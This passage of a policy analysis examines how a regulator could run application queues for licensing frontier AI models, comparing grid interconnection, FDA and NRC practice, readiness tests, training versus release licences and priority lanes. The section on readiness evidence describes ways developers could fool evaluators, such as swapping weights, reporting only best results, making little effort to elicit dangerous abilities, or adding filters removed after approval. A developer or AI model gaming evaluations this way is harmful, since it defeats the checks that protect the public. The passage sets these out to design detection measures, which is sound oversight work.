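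A cap makes applicants choose among their own projects, since each application they file leaves room for one fewer. NIH said relatively few applications came from researchers who averaged more than six a year, so its cap is better suited to stopping mass submissions than to cutting the total workload. Researchers might also try to get around the cap by naming colleagues as project leaders. The rule took effect during a turbulent period for American research funding, so it is hard to tell how much the cap contributed to any later change in applications.

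For frontier models, a cap would have to be tighter to make a difference. Suppose the regulator can complete ten reviews a year and allows each of five developers two applications. The workload then fits its capacity, however wealthy the companies are. But a developer with more finished models than places would have to hold some back, as it would under a limit of one place each.

The regulator could soften the cap by combining it with deposits. Each developer, counted with its affiliates, could file two applications a year for the price of the review and any more with a deposit based on compute. A start-up with one model would need no deposit, and a large developer could still file a third application if it was confident enough. But a company could fill its first two places with doubtful projects at little cost, and the regulator would have to examine the projects themselves to keep those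 out.

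## Readiness tests: what an applicant must show before review begins

A regulator can use a readiness test to make each applicant prove, before review starts, that it could use an approval soon. For a frontier model, "soon" might mean that the developer could begin training or release the model within 90 days of approval. In its simplest form, the test only determines who may join the queue, but some systems also use readiness to set the order of the queue.

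Readiness is separate from merit. A company with a finished model that helps people make biological weapons is ready, so the regulator should review its application and refuse it. If a university group has an admirable plan but no computers, the regulator should return its application without judging the plan, because the group is not ready.

Readiness tests combine up to three kinds of check. A completeness check tests whether the file contains the information reviewers need. Proof of means shows that the applicant has what the project requires, such as land or computing power. Proof of intent shows that the applicant plans to go ahead. Intent is the hardest to establish because any company can announce a plan. Regulators therefore look for spending that makes sense only if the project is real.

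Such evidence deters speculators much as a deposit does. If it costs $2 million to prepare and has no use outside the project, a developer loses that money by giving up, but would have had to spend it anyway to go ahead.

### Land as proof of a power plant

Grid operators ask for site control, the right to use the land where a plant will stand. Under FERC's 2003 rules, a developer without site control could still file a request by adding $10,000 to its deposit, according to OpenEI's *FERC Order No. 2003 Process for Interconnection*. It could also file several requests for one site.

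FERC's Order 2023 requires a developer to hold rights to 90 per cent of the site at filing and to all of it before the detailed study of the plant's own connection (Mayer Brown, *US Energy Regulator Adopts New Interconnection Regime*, 2023). As proof, FERC accepts ownership, a lease, an option to buy or lease, or another document that clearly gives the developer exclusive use of enough land. A deposit can replace this proof only where regulations prevent the developer from securing the land. Exclusive use means the right serves a single connection request, according to a legal summary on LexBlog, although plants that share a site can show a shared right.

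FERC had also proposed to accept evidence of intent, such as a contract to sell the plant's electricity. It dropped the idea after objections described in Advanced Energy United's *Unpacking FERC Order No. 2023's Implications for Interconnection Reform*. The industry group says the requirement did not fit the way developers build projects and discriminated against plants that sell directly into wholesale markets. A sincere applicant can therefore lack the particular proof a regulator requires.

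Options weaken the site control requirement because they let a developer secure land without a duty to build on it. Suppose landowners charge $20 an acre for a one-year option. The developer of a solar plant that needs 500 acres could then prove full site control for $10,000, the same amount developers could once pay instead of proving it. The exclusivity rule probably deters more speculation than the price of an option does, since a developer that wants ten places in line needs ten sites.

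The Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs transmission lines in the Pacific Northwest, has drafted rules on how developers must prove they control a site. The rules in BPA's *Site Control* reject letters of intent, memorandums of understanding and rights bought from someone who holds only an option on the land. They require four usable acres per megawatt of solar power, not counting roads and lakes. A developer with less land must submit a layout stamped by a licensed engineer.

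Even sound land rights don't prove that the land can be built on. *Site Control Requirements* (Lambert, 2024) reports that developers told PJM they mostly rely on desktop studies and preliminary fieldwork before filing, and put off costlier investigations until they know more about the grid connection. A developer can therefore file with 800 acres for a plant that needs 500, then drop parcels that prove unsuitable. PJM treats the site as unchanged as long as 500 of the original acres remain. This gives honest developers room for surprises, but it also lets them join the queue before they know whether the site will work.

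Checking the documents takes staff time too. NESO, Britain's grid operator, says it must check every application for duplicates. It also asks applicants to explain any overlap between their sites that the evidence does not account for.

FERC predicted in 2022 that PJM's stricter land rules would discourage speculative requests. When FERC issued Order 2023, one commissioner wrote more cautiously that site control, deposits and withdrawal penalties would help but probably not solve the problem on their own.

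### The FDA's refusal to file

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 60 days to decide whether a drug application is complete enough to review, and it can refuse to file one that isn't. Under FDA's *Good Review Practice*, specialists in each field read their part of the application and sort its defects into those the company could easily correct and those it could not. Staff tell the company about the easily corrected ones early enough for it to fix them within the 60 days, unless a more serious defect will lead to refusal anyway. A division director makes the decision. A refused company can ask for a meeting and then insist on a full review, which the agency calls filing over protest.

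The FDA refused to review only 98 of the 2,475 applications it received from 2008 to 2017, or 4 per cent, according to internal agency records analysed in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021). The rate was 6.2 per cent for new drug applications and 1.9 per cent for requests to extend an approved drug to new uses or patients. Most of the reasons were scientific, such as missing data on safety or manufacturing. In about a quarter of the refusal letters, the FDA noted that the company had ignored its earlier advice.

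By July 2019, companies had resubmitted 53 of the 98 refused applications, typically after six months, and the FDA had approved 38 of those. Companies had not resubmitted another 37, though the FDA had refused half of them more than six years earlier. Those refusals spared reviewers a full review, but we can't tell from these figures whether any of the drugs would have deserved approval. Four companies filed over protest, and none won approval. That suggests the refusals were sound, although four is a small number and the FDA made both decisions.

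An early check that stops one application in 25 is worthwhile only if it takes little effort. If each check took a tenth of the effort of a full review and none of that work carried over, 100 checks would take as much effort as ten reviews and avoid only four. The FDA gets more from its checks because its primary reviewers do them, so what they learn helps them review the applications they accept. The threat of refusal probably also improves the applications companies submit.

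The FDA's policy distinguishes a missing study from a weak one. It treats a substantive doubt about the evidence as a "filing review issue" to settle during the review, not as grounds for refusing to review an application. A dispute over Moderna's flu vaccine in February 2026 showed how easily officials can blur that distinction. Fortune's *FDA backtracks and agrees to review Moderna mRNA flu vaccine* (2026) reports that a 40,000-person Moderna trial found the vaccine more effective than a standard flu shot in people aged 50 and over. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA accepts filing for Moderna flu vaccine after swift rethink*, the FDA refused to review the application because the comparison vaccine did not reflect the best available standard of care.

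Moderna had supplied the trial, and a review exists to answer questions like whether its design was good enough, although officials could argue that a trial with the wrong comparison can't support a decision. The FDA accepted a revised application about two weeks after its refusal. CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence*, an opinion article, attributes the reversal to pressure from scientists and the drug industry.

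The public knew that the FDA had refused to review Moderna's application only because Moderna disclosed it. Companies had disclosed 16 of the 103 refusal letters that Chahal and colleagues studied, and the FDA generally may not reveal a letter while the drug is unapproved. If an AI regulator could refuse to start a review without telling the public, it could easily block a model without defending the decision. The regulator should publish its checklist in advance and each refusal promptly, with trade secrets removed.

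### Acceptance review for nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, also checks applications before reviewing them. According to NRC guidance, staff give an application a docket number only if it is complete and acceptable, and they begin the technical review only after that.

Reactor developers can start talking to Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff long before they file an application. According to the NRC's web page on the process, they submit a plan for these contacts and introduce the project at a public kick-off meeting, and the NRC starts billing them once they ask for feedback on any subject. Staff can also carry out a readiness assessment before the application arrives. *NRR Office Instruction LIC-116* describes this assessment as voluntary and separate from the acceptance review, so taking part does not guarantee that staff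 will accept the application. The NRC says the assessments improve applications.

For frontier AI, such meetings could settle which tests a model needs before the developer spends money on them. The meetings would also take reviewers' time, and with only a few reviewers, companies might have to wait for one. Billing from the first request for advice, as the NRC does, would discourage companies from asking about models they had little intention of building.

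The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) will accept an application in parts. Fermi America, a new company that wants to build four reactors in Texas, submitted the first part on 17 June 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC accepts Fermi America's partial licence application*. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) reports that by September the commission had accepted the first two parts, which contained enough information about the reactor design. Acceptance did not depend on whether the company could finance the reactors. Some American utilities have obtained reactor licences and never built the plants.

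The FDA expects a complete application at the start, except for minor parts it has agreed in advance to accept later. An AI regulator could reasonably read a developer's security documents before the model was finished. But if the first part secured a place in line, a speculator would send only the part that was easiest to prepare. An application's place should therefore date from when the regulator receives the last required part.

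### What a frontier developer could show

Six kinds of evidence could make up a readiness test for a frontier model. The strongest is the model itself or a fixed checkpoint, which is a copy of its weights saved during training. A checkpoint that performs well proves that training has worked up to that point. Submitting it costs a small developer little, but waiting to sell the model can be ruinous. A start-up that spends $5 million a month loses $10 million in a two-month queue. A company could cheat by submitting an old model and swapping in a new one later. Officials can detect a swap by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights that changes if the weights change. A developer that repaired a flaw would register a new hash and explain the change.

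A written safety argument explains why the model is safe enough for its proposed use and cites evidence for each step. It shows that the developer has considered the questions reviewers will ask. A large company has staff to write one, but a start-up might have to take two of its ten researchers off other work for a month. Consultants or a language model could produce a convincing document for a model that barely existed. The regulator's staff can make this harder by requiring each claim to cite a test of the registered checkpoint. At this stage they should check only that the argument covers every risk on the regulator's list, and leave its quality to the review.

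Developers' test results show that the model works well enough to test and give reviewers a starting point. Some tests are expensive for a small company, especially those that need specialists in biology or hacking, so the regulator might let start-ups use a shared testing service. Developers could report only their best results, test a weaker version or make little effort to draw out dangerous abilities. Rerunning a random sample of the tests on the registered checkpoint would catch the crudest cheating, but a lack of effort is harder to detect. The readiness test should have no pass mark, because developers would have a reason not to look for alarming results if those results kept an application out of review.

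Evaluators also need working access to the model, perhaps including a version without its usual safeguards. Providing it shows that the review could begin the same day. Running the model for a few evaluators costs much less than training it, though a start-up may need an engineer to support them. However, a developer could connect the evaluators to a different model, or add filters that it would remove after approval. To detect this, the regulator could run the registered weights on its own computers and compare the answers, but it would then hold a copy that someone might try to steal.

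A readiness test can require a recent outside audit of the security protecting every copy of the model's weights, leaving the review to judge whether that security is good enough. The audit could be the most expensive requirement for a small developer that ran its own computers. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests a way to share the cost. Microsoft could hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI could then apply to train a model in one of them. A start-up that rented space in a licensed centre could rely on the centre's audit for much of its own proof. However, it might still leave unprotected copies on employees' machines, and probably only an inspection would find them.

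Contracted computing power is the closest counterpart to site control. It shows that a developer could train a model or serve it to customers. Companies that own data centres already have it, but a start-up would have to pay a supplier to reserve it. If a $100 million training run required a 5 per cent reservation fee, the start-up would risk $5 million before review began. An applicant could also get around the requirement by offering a contract that it can cancel for free, or by using the same chips to support several applications.

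The regulator could follow the rules for land by rejecting letters of intent and requiring each application to have its own share of computing time. A data centre that sustains 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second needs about 29 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It could support three such applications in 90 days, and staff could return a fourth. This limit would restrain large developers as well as small ones.

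### Review before training or after

Requiring a finished model screens out most speculative applications, but it means a dangerous model may already exist before officials review it. Smith warns that a rival country could steal a model trained in an insecure data centre. The developer could also use the model internally while waiting for permission to release it. Officials may find it harder to refuse a company that has spent $1 billion on a finished product than one that has spent $1 million on a plan.

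Review before training avoids these problems but has to rely on forecasts. Smith points out that even leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems after training and releasing a model, so reviewers can't learn from a plan exactly what the model will do. But they can judge the data centre's security, the schedule of tests and the results that would make the developer stop. Each kind of readiness evidence therefore takes a different form at the two stages.

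| Evidence | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model | None yet | The version the developer will release |
| Safety argument | When it will test, and when it will stop | Why the results support release |
| Test results | Results from its previous model | Results from this model |
| Evaluator access | A signed agreement for access during the run | A working connection |
| Secured weights | An audit of the data centre | An audit of every copy |
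| Computing power | Enough reserved for the run | Enough to serve evaluators and customers |

Licensing could have two stages. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) points to nuclear power, where a developer needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it. The AI equivalents would be a training licence and a release licence.

The extra work from a training licence depends on how many plans developers file. Suppose they finish 20 models a year, each release review takes 30 reviewer-weeks, and the total is 600. If they also propose ten runs that fail or never start, a training licence would add 30 reviews. At six weeks each, these would add 180 reviewer-weeks. Reviewers who already knew the developer's security and test plans might save four weeks on each finished model, which would bring the total down to 700 weeks, 17 per cent more than for release reviews alone. If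 developers filed 60 plans instead of 30, the total would be 880 weeks, 47 per cent more than for release reviews alone. Proof of contracted computing power would therefore matter most at the training stage.

Requiring proof of reserved chips is harder than requiring proof of land, because idle chips are much more expensive to hold than an option on a field. If a developer had reserved 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 30-day wait for a training licence would cost it $144 million. The regulator should therefore accept a reservation that begins after the expected decision date, and it would have to decide by that date.

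Smith notes that a law could cover training by requiring only a release licence and making it depend on how safely the developer had trained the model. Each model would then need only one review. The risk of losing the right to release would give most developers a strong reason to train safely, but officials could not undo a theft that had happened months before the review.

Alternatively, the regulator could give each developer a yearly licence that covers training, and require a short notice of each run. With five developers, five reviews would replace the 30 in the example, and even at 20 weeks each they would take 100 weeks instead of 180. But nobody would examine an unusual run before it started, so the regulator could require a separate training licence for runs that are far larger than the developer's last one or use a new method. It could also adopt Smith's proposal for tests at regular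 intervals during training, and make the developer pause if a result crossed a limit set in advance. For about five well-known developers, this mixture looks better than a full review of every plan.

Any training licence should state plainly what it permits. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Without such a definition, a company that has spent $1 billion under a training licence might argue that officials led it to expect permission to release the model.

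## Who is reviewed first: arrival, readiness, need or official choice

When several developers have complete applications and the regulator has one free review team, it needs a rule for choosing which model the team tests first. The rule affects who waits and what developers will do to avoid waiting, but not how many reviews the regulator can finish.

| Rule | Who goes first | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
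| Arrival | The earliest filer | Filing early |
| Readiness | The first applicant to prove it could use an approval soon | Finishing the project, or at least the proof |
| Need | The applicant whose project best fits an official plan | Building what the plan asks for, or describing a project that way |
| Official choice | Whoever officials select | Persuading officials |

Most real systems mix these rules.

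### Arrival: the generic-drug race

Arrival order is the easiest rule to check because it depends only on when each application came in. It also leaves officials little room to favor friends. But it can greatly reward an applicant for filing a few minutes before the others, as happened with generic drug makers in the United States.

In 1984 Congress offered a reward to makers of generic drugs, which are copies of brand-name medicines, for challenging the patents on the originals. Lietzan and Post (2016), in *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity*, explain that the first company to file such a challenge won 180 days in which the FDA could not approve a later challenger's copy. During that time the winner competed only with the brand-name drug, and it could charge more because generic prices fall as more makers enter.

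For years the FDA granted 180-day exclusivity only to a generic drug company that the patent holder had sued and that had won the case. Three applicants qualified between 1984 and 1998. Then the courts rejected that condition, and the first company to submit a substantially complete application qualified. More than 60 applications earned exclusivity in the next five years, according to FDA's *180-Day Exclusivity When Multiple ANDAs Are Submitted on the Same Day* (2003).

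Companies often knew the first day they could file, so they or their representatives began camping beside an FDA building, for one day to more than three weeks. The property owners eventually banned the lines as unsafe. In July 2003 the FDA announced that everyone who filed a complete challenge on the first day would count as first and share the 180 days. It saw no public health reason to reward a company for filing minutes or seconds ahead of another. It also wanted to avoid the randomness of a lottery and to end disputes over who had arrived first, which had come to depend on video evidence.

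Sharing removed the advantage of being first in line outside the building. Companies still had a strong reason to file on the first day, so they kept racing to prepare their applications.

The drug companies were racing for a commercial prize rather than an earlier review, but reviewing AI models in order of arrival could create a similar prize for their developers. Suppose two rivals file on the same morning, and one team reviews both models, taking 30 days for each. If both pass, the company that filed earlier can sell its model for 30 days before its rival may launch. The regulator could remove that head start by announcing both decisions together, but then the first model would stay off the market for 30 days after passing.

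### Readiness: does it reward a race to finish training?

Under first-come, first-served, a developer that files a plan in January stays ahead of one that files a finished model in March, even if the first developer's training slips to the autumn. Under first-ready, first-served, an applicant's place dates from the day it passes the readiness test. The March applicant passes at once and moves ahead of the January applicant, which could not have used its earlier place anyway because it had nothing for reviewers to test.

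American grid operators adopted this principle partly because, when they studied projects one at a time, a single suspended project could stall many others (Moaveni, Campbell and colleagues, 2025, *Interconnection Queue Rationing Reforms*).

If the regulator accepted only complete applications with a finished model, reviewing release licence applications by arrival or by readiness would give nearly the same order. The two rules differ most for training licences, because a developer can apply for one with only a plan.

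Reviewing models in the order they are ready may encourage developers to rush. Competition already rewards the company that finishes training first, and a queue can increase that reward. Suppose developer A has just finished training and planned to spend 14 days on safety tests before filing, while developer B will be ready to file on day 10. One team reviews both models and takes 30 days for each.

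| | A runs its tests | A skips its tests |
|---|---|---|
| A files | Day 14 | Day 0 |
| B files | Day 10 | Day 10 |
| Decision on A | Day 70 | Day 30 |
| Decision on B | Day 40 | Day 60 |

By skipping 14 days of tests, A gets its answer 40 days sooner, and B waits 20 days longer. The regulator could send failed applications to the back of the line, but that would be a weak deterrent here, because A could repair a failed model during B's review and get a second decision by day 90. If A would certainly pass after testing and cares only about its average decision date, it still does better by skipping the tests unless it thinks the untested model's chance of failing is above two in three.

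Counting the safety tests as part of readiness works better, because A then cannot file before day 14. A could still run the tests carelessly, so reviewers would have to repeat some of them. Faster reviews also help. If each review took three days, skipping the tests would get A its decision only 14 days sooner, the time it saved by not testing.

Under either measure, companies still benefit from finishing training sooner, which favours those that can buy more chips. Changing the order of the queue would not slow anyone down, so a regulator that considers fast training dangerous in itself would need a limit on its speed, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period.

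### Need: Britain's rebuilt grid queue

Britain used to connect power projects in order of application. By 2025 its queue held more than 738 gigawatts, while the country needed only 200 to 225 gigawatts of clean generating capacity by 2030, according to NESO's *About Connections Reform*. In April 2025 the energy regulator, Ofgem, approved a new rule that a project would get a firm connection date only if it was both ready and needed.

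The rule measures need by the government's Clean Power 2030 plan, which sets a capacity range for each technology. The plan also divides the capacity for solar, onshore wind and batteries among regions. NESO, the grid operator, subtracted what developers had already built and filled the remaining space with ready projects, first for 2030 and then for 2035. Projects that fitted would receive a "Gate 2" offer with a connection date. The rest would receive a "Gate 1" offer with no fixed date and could apply again later.

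In one large exception, NESO treated a ready project as needed, regardless of the plan, if the project had a contract to connect by the end of 2026 or had made significant progress. The Welsh Government's *Note of call with NESO on Connections Reform* (2026) records NESO as saying that it had aimed to protect projects in which developers had already invested money.

NESO published the results on 8 December 2025, giving priority to 283 GW of generation and storage and 99 GW of large electricity users. *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) uses NESO's data to break down another 554.8 GW that received no fixed date. Developers of 205.7 GW chose that status themselves, and developers of 127.3 GW never applied for a firm place. Another 217.3 GW was ready but exceeded the plan's limits. Only 4.5 GW formally failed the readiness test. These figures add up to more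 than the old queue, so NESO must have counted the two differently.

Asking for proof therefore seems to have reduced the queue more than checking it did. Projects with 60 per cent of the undated capacity did not apply for a firm place. Their developers gave no reasons, and some may have been sincere but late.

The plan set how much of each technology would get in, but NESO still needed a way to choose among projects using the same technology. NESO's *Delivery pipeline outcomes* (2025) explains why each group of ready projects missed out.

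| Who went ahead | Ready capacity left out | Technologies left out |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with protected status | 170 GW | Batteries, onshore wind, gas |
| Earlier applicants | 41.5 GW | Solar, long-duration storage |
| More advanced projects | 4.5 GW | Offshore wind |
| Projects with a regulated revenue guarantee | 1.2 GW | Cables to other countries |

Places in a queue meant to follow need therefore depended mostly on past investment, and order of arrival still decided most of the solar places. The last solar project admitted had signed its contract in September 2021 in one region and in June 2025 in another.

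The exception let in far more batteries than planned. The plan called for 23 to 27 GW by 2030, but NESO gave places to 83 GW, all of it protected, and turned away 153 GW that was ready. S&P Global (2026) attributes the surplus to the protection for projects with planning consent or certain government-backed contracts, combined with how quickly batteries win consent. By April 2026 officials were considering whether to remove the protection. *UK regulator looks to cut down BESS interconnection backlog* (Green, 2026) reports that Ofgem said in September it was minded to approve a refundable financial commitment for batteries, starting at £3,000 a megawatt and rising to £25,000. Britain, which had tried to order the queue by need, may therefore use deposits to shorten it as well.

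Developers who lost their places object that they had spent time and money under the old rules. *Smart Power*, from the law firm Osborne Clarke, warned that a much later date or a different connection point could make a sound project unviable, and expected legal claims. Another law firm, SHMA, advises that Ofgem is unlikely to put a project back in the queue and that its guidance rules out financial compensation.

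Projects given priority have also had problems. Of 340 protected projects that were due to keep their date and connection point, 210 will have one or both changed, according to Ofgem's *Update on delays to connection dates for some TMO4+ Protected Projects* (2026). The grid companies contributed to about 135 of the delays, and developers alone caused about 75. The head of the solar trade body said in pv magazine's *UK grid connections reform mishandled, regulator finds* (2026) that many offers cost far more than developers expected and that some were wrong.

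Ofgem's *End-scheme assessment of NESO's BP3 performance* (2026) credits NESO with restructuring the queue but finds that it missed deadlines and sent inaccurate offers. Full delivery has slipped to March 2027, and 69 per cent of survey respondents rated NESO's work on the reform below expectations. Nobody yet knows whether projects will connect sooner. The National Audit Office found in September 2026 that the government, Ofgem and NESO were not tracking whether they do, as Anthony at GridteamAI notes.

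Need would be much harder to define for frontier models. A planner can estimate how many gigawatts of batteries a country can use, but not how many general-purpose models. A regulator also cannot easily put useful models first and dangerous ones last, because a model that finds software flaws for companies to repair can also find them for attackers. Developers would soon learn to describe every model as meeting a need in the plan. A regulator could still use need narrowly, for example by moving a repair for a dangerous flaw in a released model to the front of the queue.

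### Official choice: two fast lanes on the American grid

Officials can also let selected applicants go ahead of everyone else. Two American grid operators did so in 2025 because they expected power shortages before enough new plants could get through their ordinary queues.

In December 2024, PJM proposed its Reliability Resource Initiative, which would add about 50 projects to a study group whose other members had applied in 2020 and 2021. Joining that group would save the added projects about 18 months. An applicant had to commit to ten years in PJM's capacity market, where plants are paid to be available, and post a deposit of $4,000 a megawatt, which it would lose if it withdrew. PJM scored each project out of 100, with up to 65 points for how much dependable power it would add and where, and up to 35 for how likely it was to start on time.

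PJM received 94 applications and chose 51 projects totaling 11.8 GW. Most of that capacity was gas, and none of the projects was a new wind or solar farm.

MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest and part of the South, calls its lane the Expedited Resource Addition Study. A state regulator or similar authority must certify that the area faces a shortage and that the project would help relieve it. The applicant pays a non-refundable $100,000 and another $24,000 per megawatt. MISO can admit at most 68 projects in total, and the lane must close by the end of August 2027.

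The first window, in August 2025, drew 49 projects, about three quarters of them gas plants. MISO took ten into its first round: five gas plants, three solar projects, a wind farm and a battery. Moaveni and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how MISO chooses projects when a window is too full. They describe a published ranking in one place and order of arrival in another.

FERC accepted PJM's plan in February 2025. It found that the risk of a shortage was urgent and that the plan was narrowly tailored to it. The lane would open only once, and the commission expected the deposits and the shared study to limit harm to others. Commissioner Judy Chang dissented, calling the preference for large projects over fast ones "poorly designed". FERC rejected MISO's first proposal but approved a revised version in July 2025.

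Moaveni and colleagues, of the consultancy Grid Strategies, object that these lanes ration access to the grid and can discriminate between similar applicants. They do not oppose all rationing, because they count every queue as rationing, even one in order of arrival. They distinguish rules that use objective criteria and treat every technology alike from rules that leave room for discretion or favour incumbents. They say that PJM's scoring favoured gas plants, and that MISO's certificates favour established utilities, partly because state officials can choose whom to certify without holding a competition. PJM also changed the rules for developers who had been waiting since 2020 and did nothing to shield them from extra costs.

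The consultants wrote for a renewable energy group whose members stood to lose from priority lanes filled with gas plants. A grid operator facing a shortage also has a legitimate reason to prefer plants that can run on windless nights. But the consultants' criticism would apply even if gas were the right choice, because PJM did not require firm start dates and the favoured projects might not arrive in time. By October 2025 those projects faced an estimated $3 billion in grid upgrades, and one or more of them could owe as much as $1.3 billion.

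### Why a fast lane lengthens the other waits

If reviewers can't work faster, a fast lane shortens one applicant's wait only by adding the same number of days to other applicants' waits. Suppose ten applications are waiting and each review takes three days. Moving the last application to the front gets it reviewed 27 days sooner but delays each of the other nine by three days, also 27 in total.

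The same holds in a queue that keeps receiving applications. In the earlier example, an agency that could complete ten reviews a month and received nine filings made applicants wait an average of 27 days for a review to begin. With a fast lane, the standard formula for everyone outside it is

ordinary wait = wait without the lane / (1 − *f*),

where *f* is the share of the agency's total capacity that the lane uses. The formula assumes that lane applications take as long to review as others and that reviewers finish the case in hand before starting an urgent one.

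| Filings a month in the fast lane | Wait in the lane | Wait for everyone else | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27 days | 27 days |
| 1 of 9 | 3 days | 30 days | 27 days |
| 3 of 9 | 4 days | 39 days | 27 days |
| 6 of 9 | 7 days | 68 days | 27 days |

A small priority lane delays other applicants only a little. As it grows, ordinary applicants wait longer and have more reason to seek a place in it, which makes it grow further.

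A priority lane can reduce the average wait if its applications take less time to review. Suppose a 30-day review of a new model and a two-day review of a safety repair are both waiting. Reviewing the repair first delays the new model by two days, whereas reviewing the model first would delay the repair by 30. The grid operator PJM used this logic when it gave a quicker process to backlogged projects that needed less than $5 million of grid upgrades. A lane with additional reviewers would not delay other applications, although those reviewers might have helped more in the main queue.

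On the grid, a fast lane can also use up spare capacity on the power lines. None of MISO's first ten projects had to pay for grid upgrades, while recent groups in the ordinary queue faced upgrade bills in the billions. MISO studied the ten without counting earlier applicants that had not yet signed agreements, and assumed some large new lines would exist. A frontier model cleared early would take only reviewers' time from its rivals, unless the law capped the number or size of training runs.

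### Favouritism and the case for discretion

The informal clearances of summer 2026 came closest to pure official choice, because the government had published neither a standard nor an order of review. Two think tanks that usually disagree both think this invites favouritism.

The Center for American Progress says that under a secret framework, officials could let one party's national committee use a new model before an election and deny it to the other. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The think tank considers retaliation plausible because the Defense Department has been fighting Anthropic in court since early 2026 over whether to label the company a supply chain risk. It also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of release.

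The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes drug-style approval for AI but argues that informal approval may be worse. Under a system set up by Congress, officials would have to give public reasons, and companies could appeal. Anthropic instead had to negotiate privately to get the export controls lifted, and according to Cato, the government had justified them with verbal evidence rather than an expert report.

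Neither organisation documents a case in which officials cleared a friend's model ahead of a rival's. The Center for American Progress presents its election and investment examples as hypothetical and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders would struggle to find such favouritism even if it existed. In a queue with 30-day reviews, an official can give one company a month's lead by reviewing its model before a rival's, and the rival has no refusal to appeal.

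The security case for discretion is that a regulator can't list in advance every ability a model might have, and that explaining why one ability is alarming may teach attackers what to look for. Officials may also learn from intelligence that a hostile group is about to exploit a flaw that a model in the queue could help repair. For reasons like these, the Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

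These are good reasons to keep some evidence secret and to let officials act quickly, but weaker reasons to let them reorder a licensing queue at will. Under a licensing system, a model stays off the market until reviewers approve it, so officials don't need to move a dangerous one back in the queue to protect the public. They sometimes need to move an application forward, and a rule can allow that without leaving the whole order to their judgment.

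### What published criteria would repair

Published criteria would let a developer predict its place in the queue and let outsiders check whether officials had treated similar companies alike. A regulator that wanted to favour one company would also have to find a general rule that suited it.

PJM published its scoring system, but the weights still produced a list without new wind or solar. MISO published its conditions too, but one of them is a certificate from another official, which moved part of the discretion to the states. An AI regulator could shift discretion in the same way by giving points for "national importance" and letting an agency decide what that meant. Points for security experience or government contracts would favour the leading companies, even though they look neutral.

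A published exception can stay narrow if its conditions are specific. Britain let developers seek special designation for highly innovative technologies or projects with very long lead times that fell outside the national plan. NESO's *Connections Reform Detailed Results Data* (2026) reports that five projects applied and none qualified. The exception did not become a second queue, though its test may have been too strict.

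Moaveni and colleagues propose a fast lane that opens only when a shortage exceeds a preset threshold and someone independent of the applicants has verified the shortage. The operator would limit the lane to the size of the shortage, rank applicants by published scores, pay for independent audits of the scoring and close the lane once the shortage ended.

For frontier models, the trigger could be a confirmed flaw in a released model or an attack that a model awaiting review could help stop. The regulator could reserve at most a tenth of its review capacity for such cases. In the example, that would raise everyone else's wait from 27 days to 30. Each time officials moved an application up the queue, they would publish the date, the criterion they used and the number of applications they delayed. An auditor with security clearance could examine any reasons they had to keep secret.

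Courts should be able to review these decisions, but a lawsuit would often take longer than the delay it challenged. A judge could not restore the month a developer lost while its rival had the market to itself, so the main safeguards would have to be the public record and the limit on the lane, which apply before anyone sues.

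## Reviewing applications in batches, and whether the US grid reforms worked

A regulator can group applicants who file at about the same time instead of ranking them. In cluster review, it opens a filing window, gives every application from that window equal priority and studies them jointly. Simple batching is looser, because the applications wait together and reviewers open them on the same day but study each one separately.

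Reviewing applications in batches saves some preparation, and it can also show what would happen if all the applicants went ahead, which separate reviews cannot. Grid engineers need to know this because a line may have room for any one of ten power plants but not for all ten.

### One cycle on the American grid

According to the law firm Van Ness Feldman, FERC's Order 2023 gives developers a 45-day window to file and then 60 days to withdraw without penalty. The operator then has 150 days to study the whole group, and it repeats the study if withdrawals make that necessary.

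PJM runs its own version of batch review, with three joint studies. For its first new cycle, developers had to supply a signed study agreement, two deposits, proof of site control and technical data by 27 April 2026 (Nestel, 2026, *Cycle 01 Application Reminders*). PJM received 811 applications and accepted 715. When the first study began on 28 September, 617 were left (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process*). Those that had dropped out got their readiness deposits back.

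PJM's last completed cycle, which reviewed projects from its old queue, shows how the later stages work. After each of the first two studies, developers saw their estimated costs and reached a "decision point", where they had to add to their deposits or leave. The table uses PJM's figures.

| Stage | Projects studied | Average length of study | Withdrawals in the six months from the start of the stage |
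|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 306 | 120 days | 32 |
| Second study | 216 | 183 days | 67 |
| Third study | 130 | 152 days | 83 |

Another 96 projects had withdrawn in the six months before the first study, when withdrawing wasted the least work. Only seven withdrew in the six months after PJM completed the agreements. Projects that withdrew had spent an average of 536 days in the cycle, so the decision points did not remove doubtful projects quickly.

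They did let PJM deal with many withdrawals at once. Advanced Energy United notes that clusters limit restudies but do not eliminate them.

New England's first full cluster shows how a cycle ends. The grid operator scheduled its final report for 6 August 2026 and draft connection agreements for 21 August. Developers then had until 20 October to negotiate. After that, any that had not chosen to sign the agreement, file it unsigned or dispute its terms would lose their place. The operator would decide whether it needed a restudy only after the next deposits fell due. It planned to run any restudy while preparing for the next group, so that withdrawals from one cycle would not delay the next window.

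### What a group gains and loses

Shared analysis can save a lot of time. Under New England's old rules, engineers expected one study to take nine months. In the cluster, they completed the equivalent of 18 studies in about eight months, according to ISO New England's *Transitional Cluster Study Accomplishments and Next Steps* (2026). They needed to build and check only one set of grid models for the whole group. The cluster was not 18 times faster, however, because engineers could have worked on several separate studies at once.

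Equal priority also ends the kind of race that generic-drug companies ran, because a power developer gains nothing by filing on the first day of a window instead of the last.

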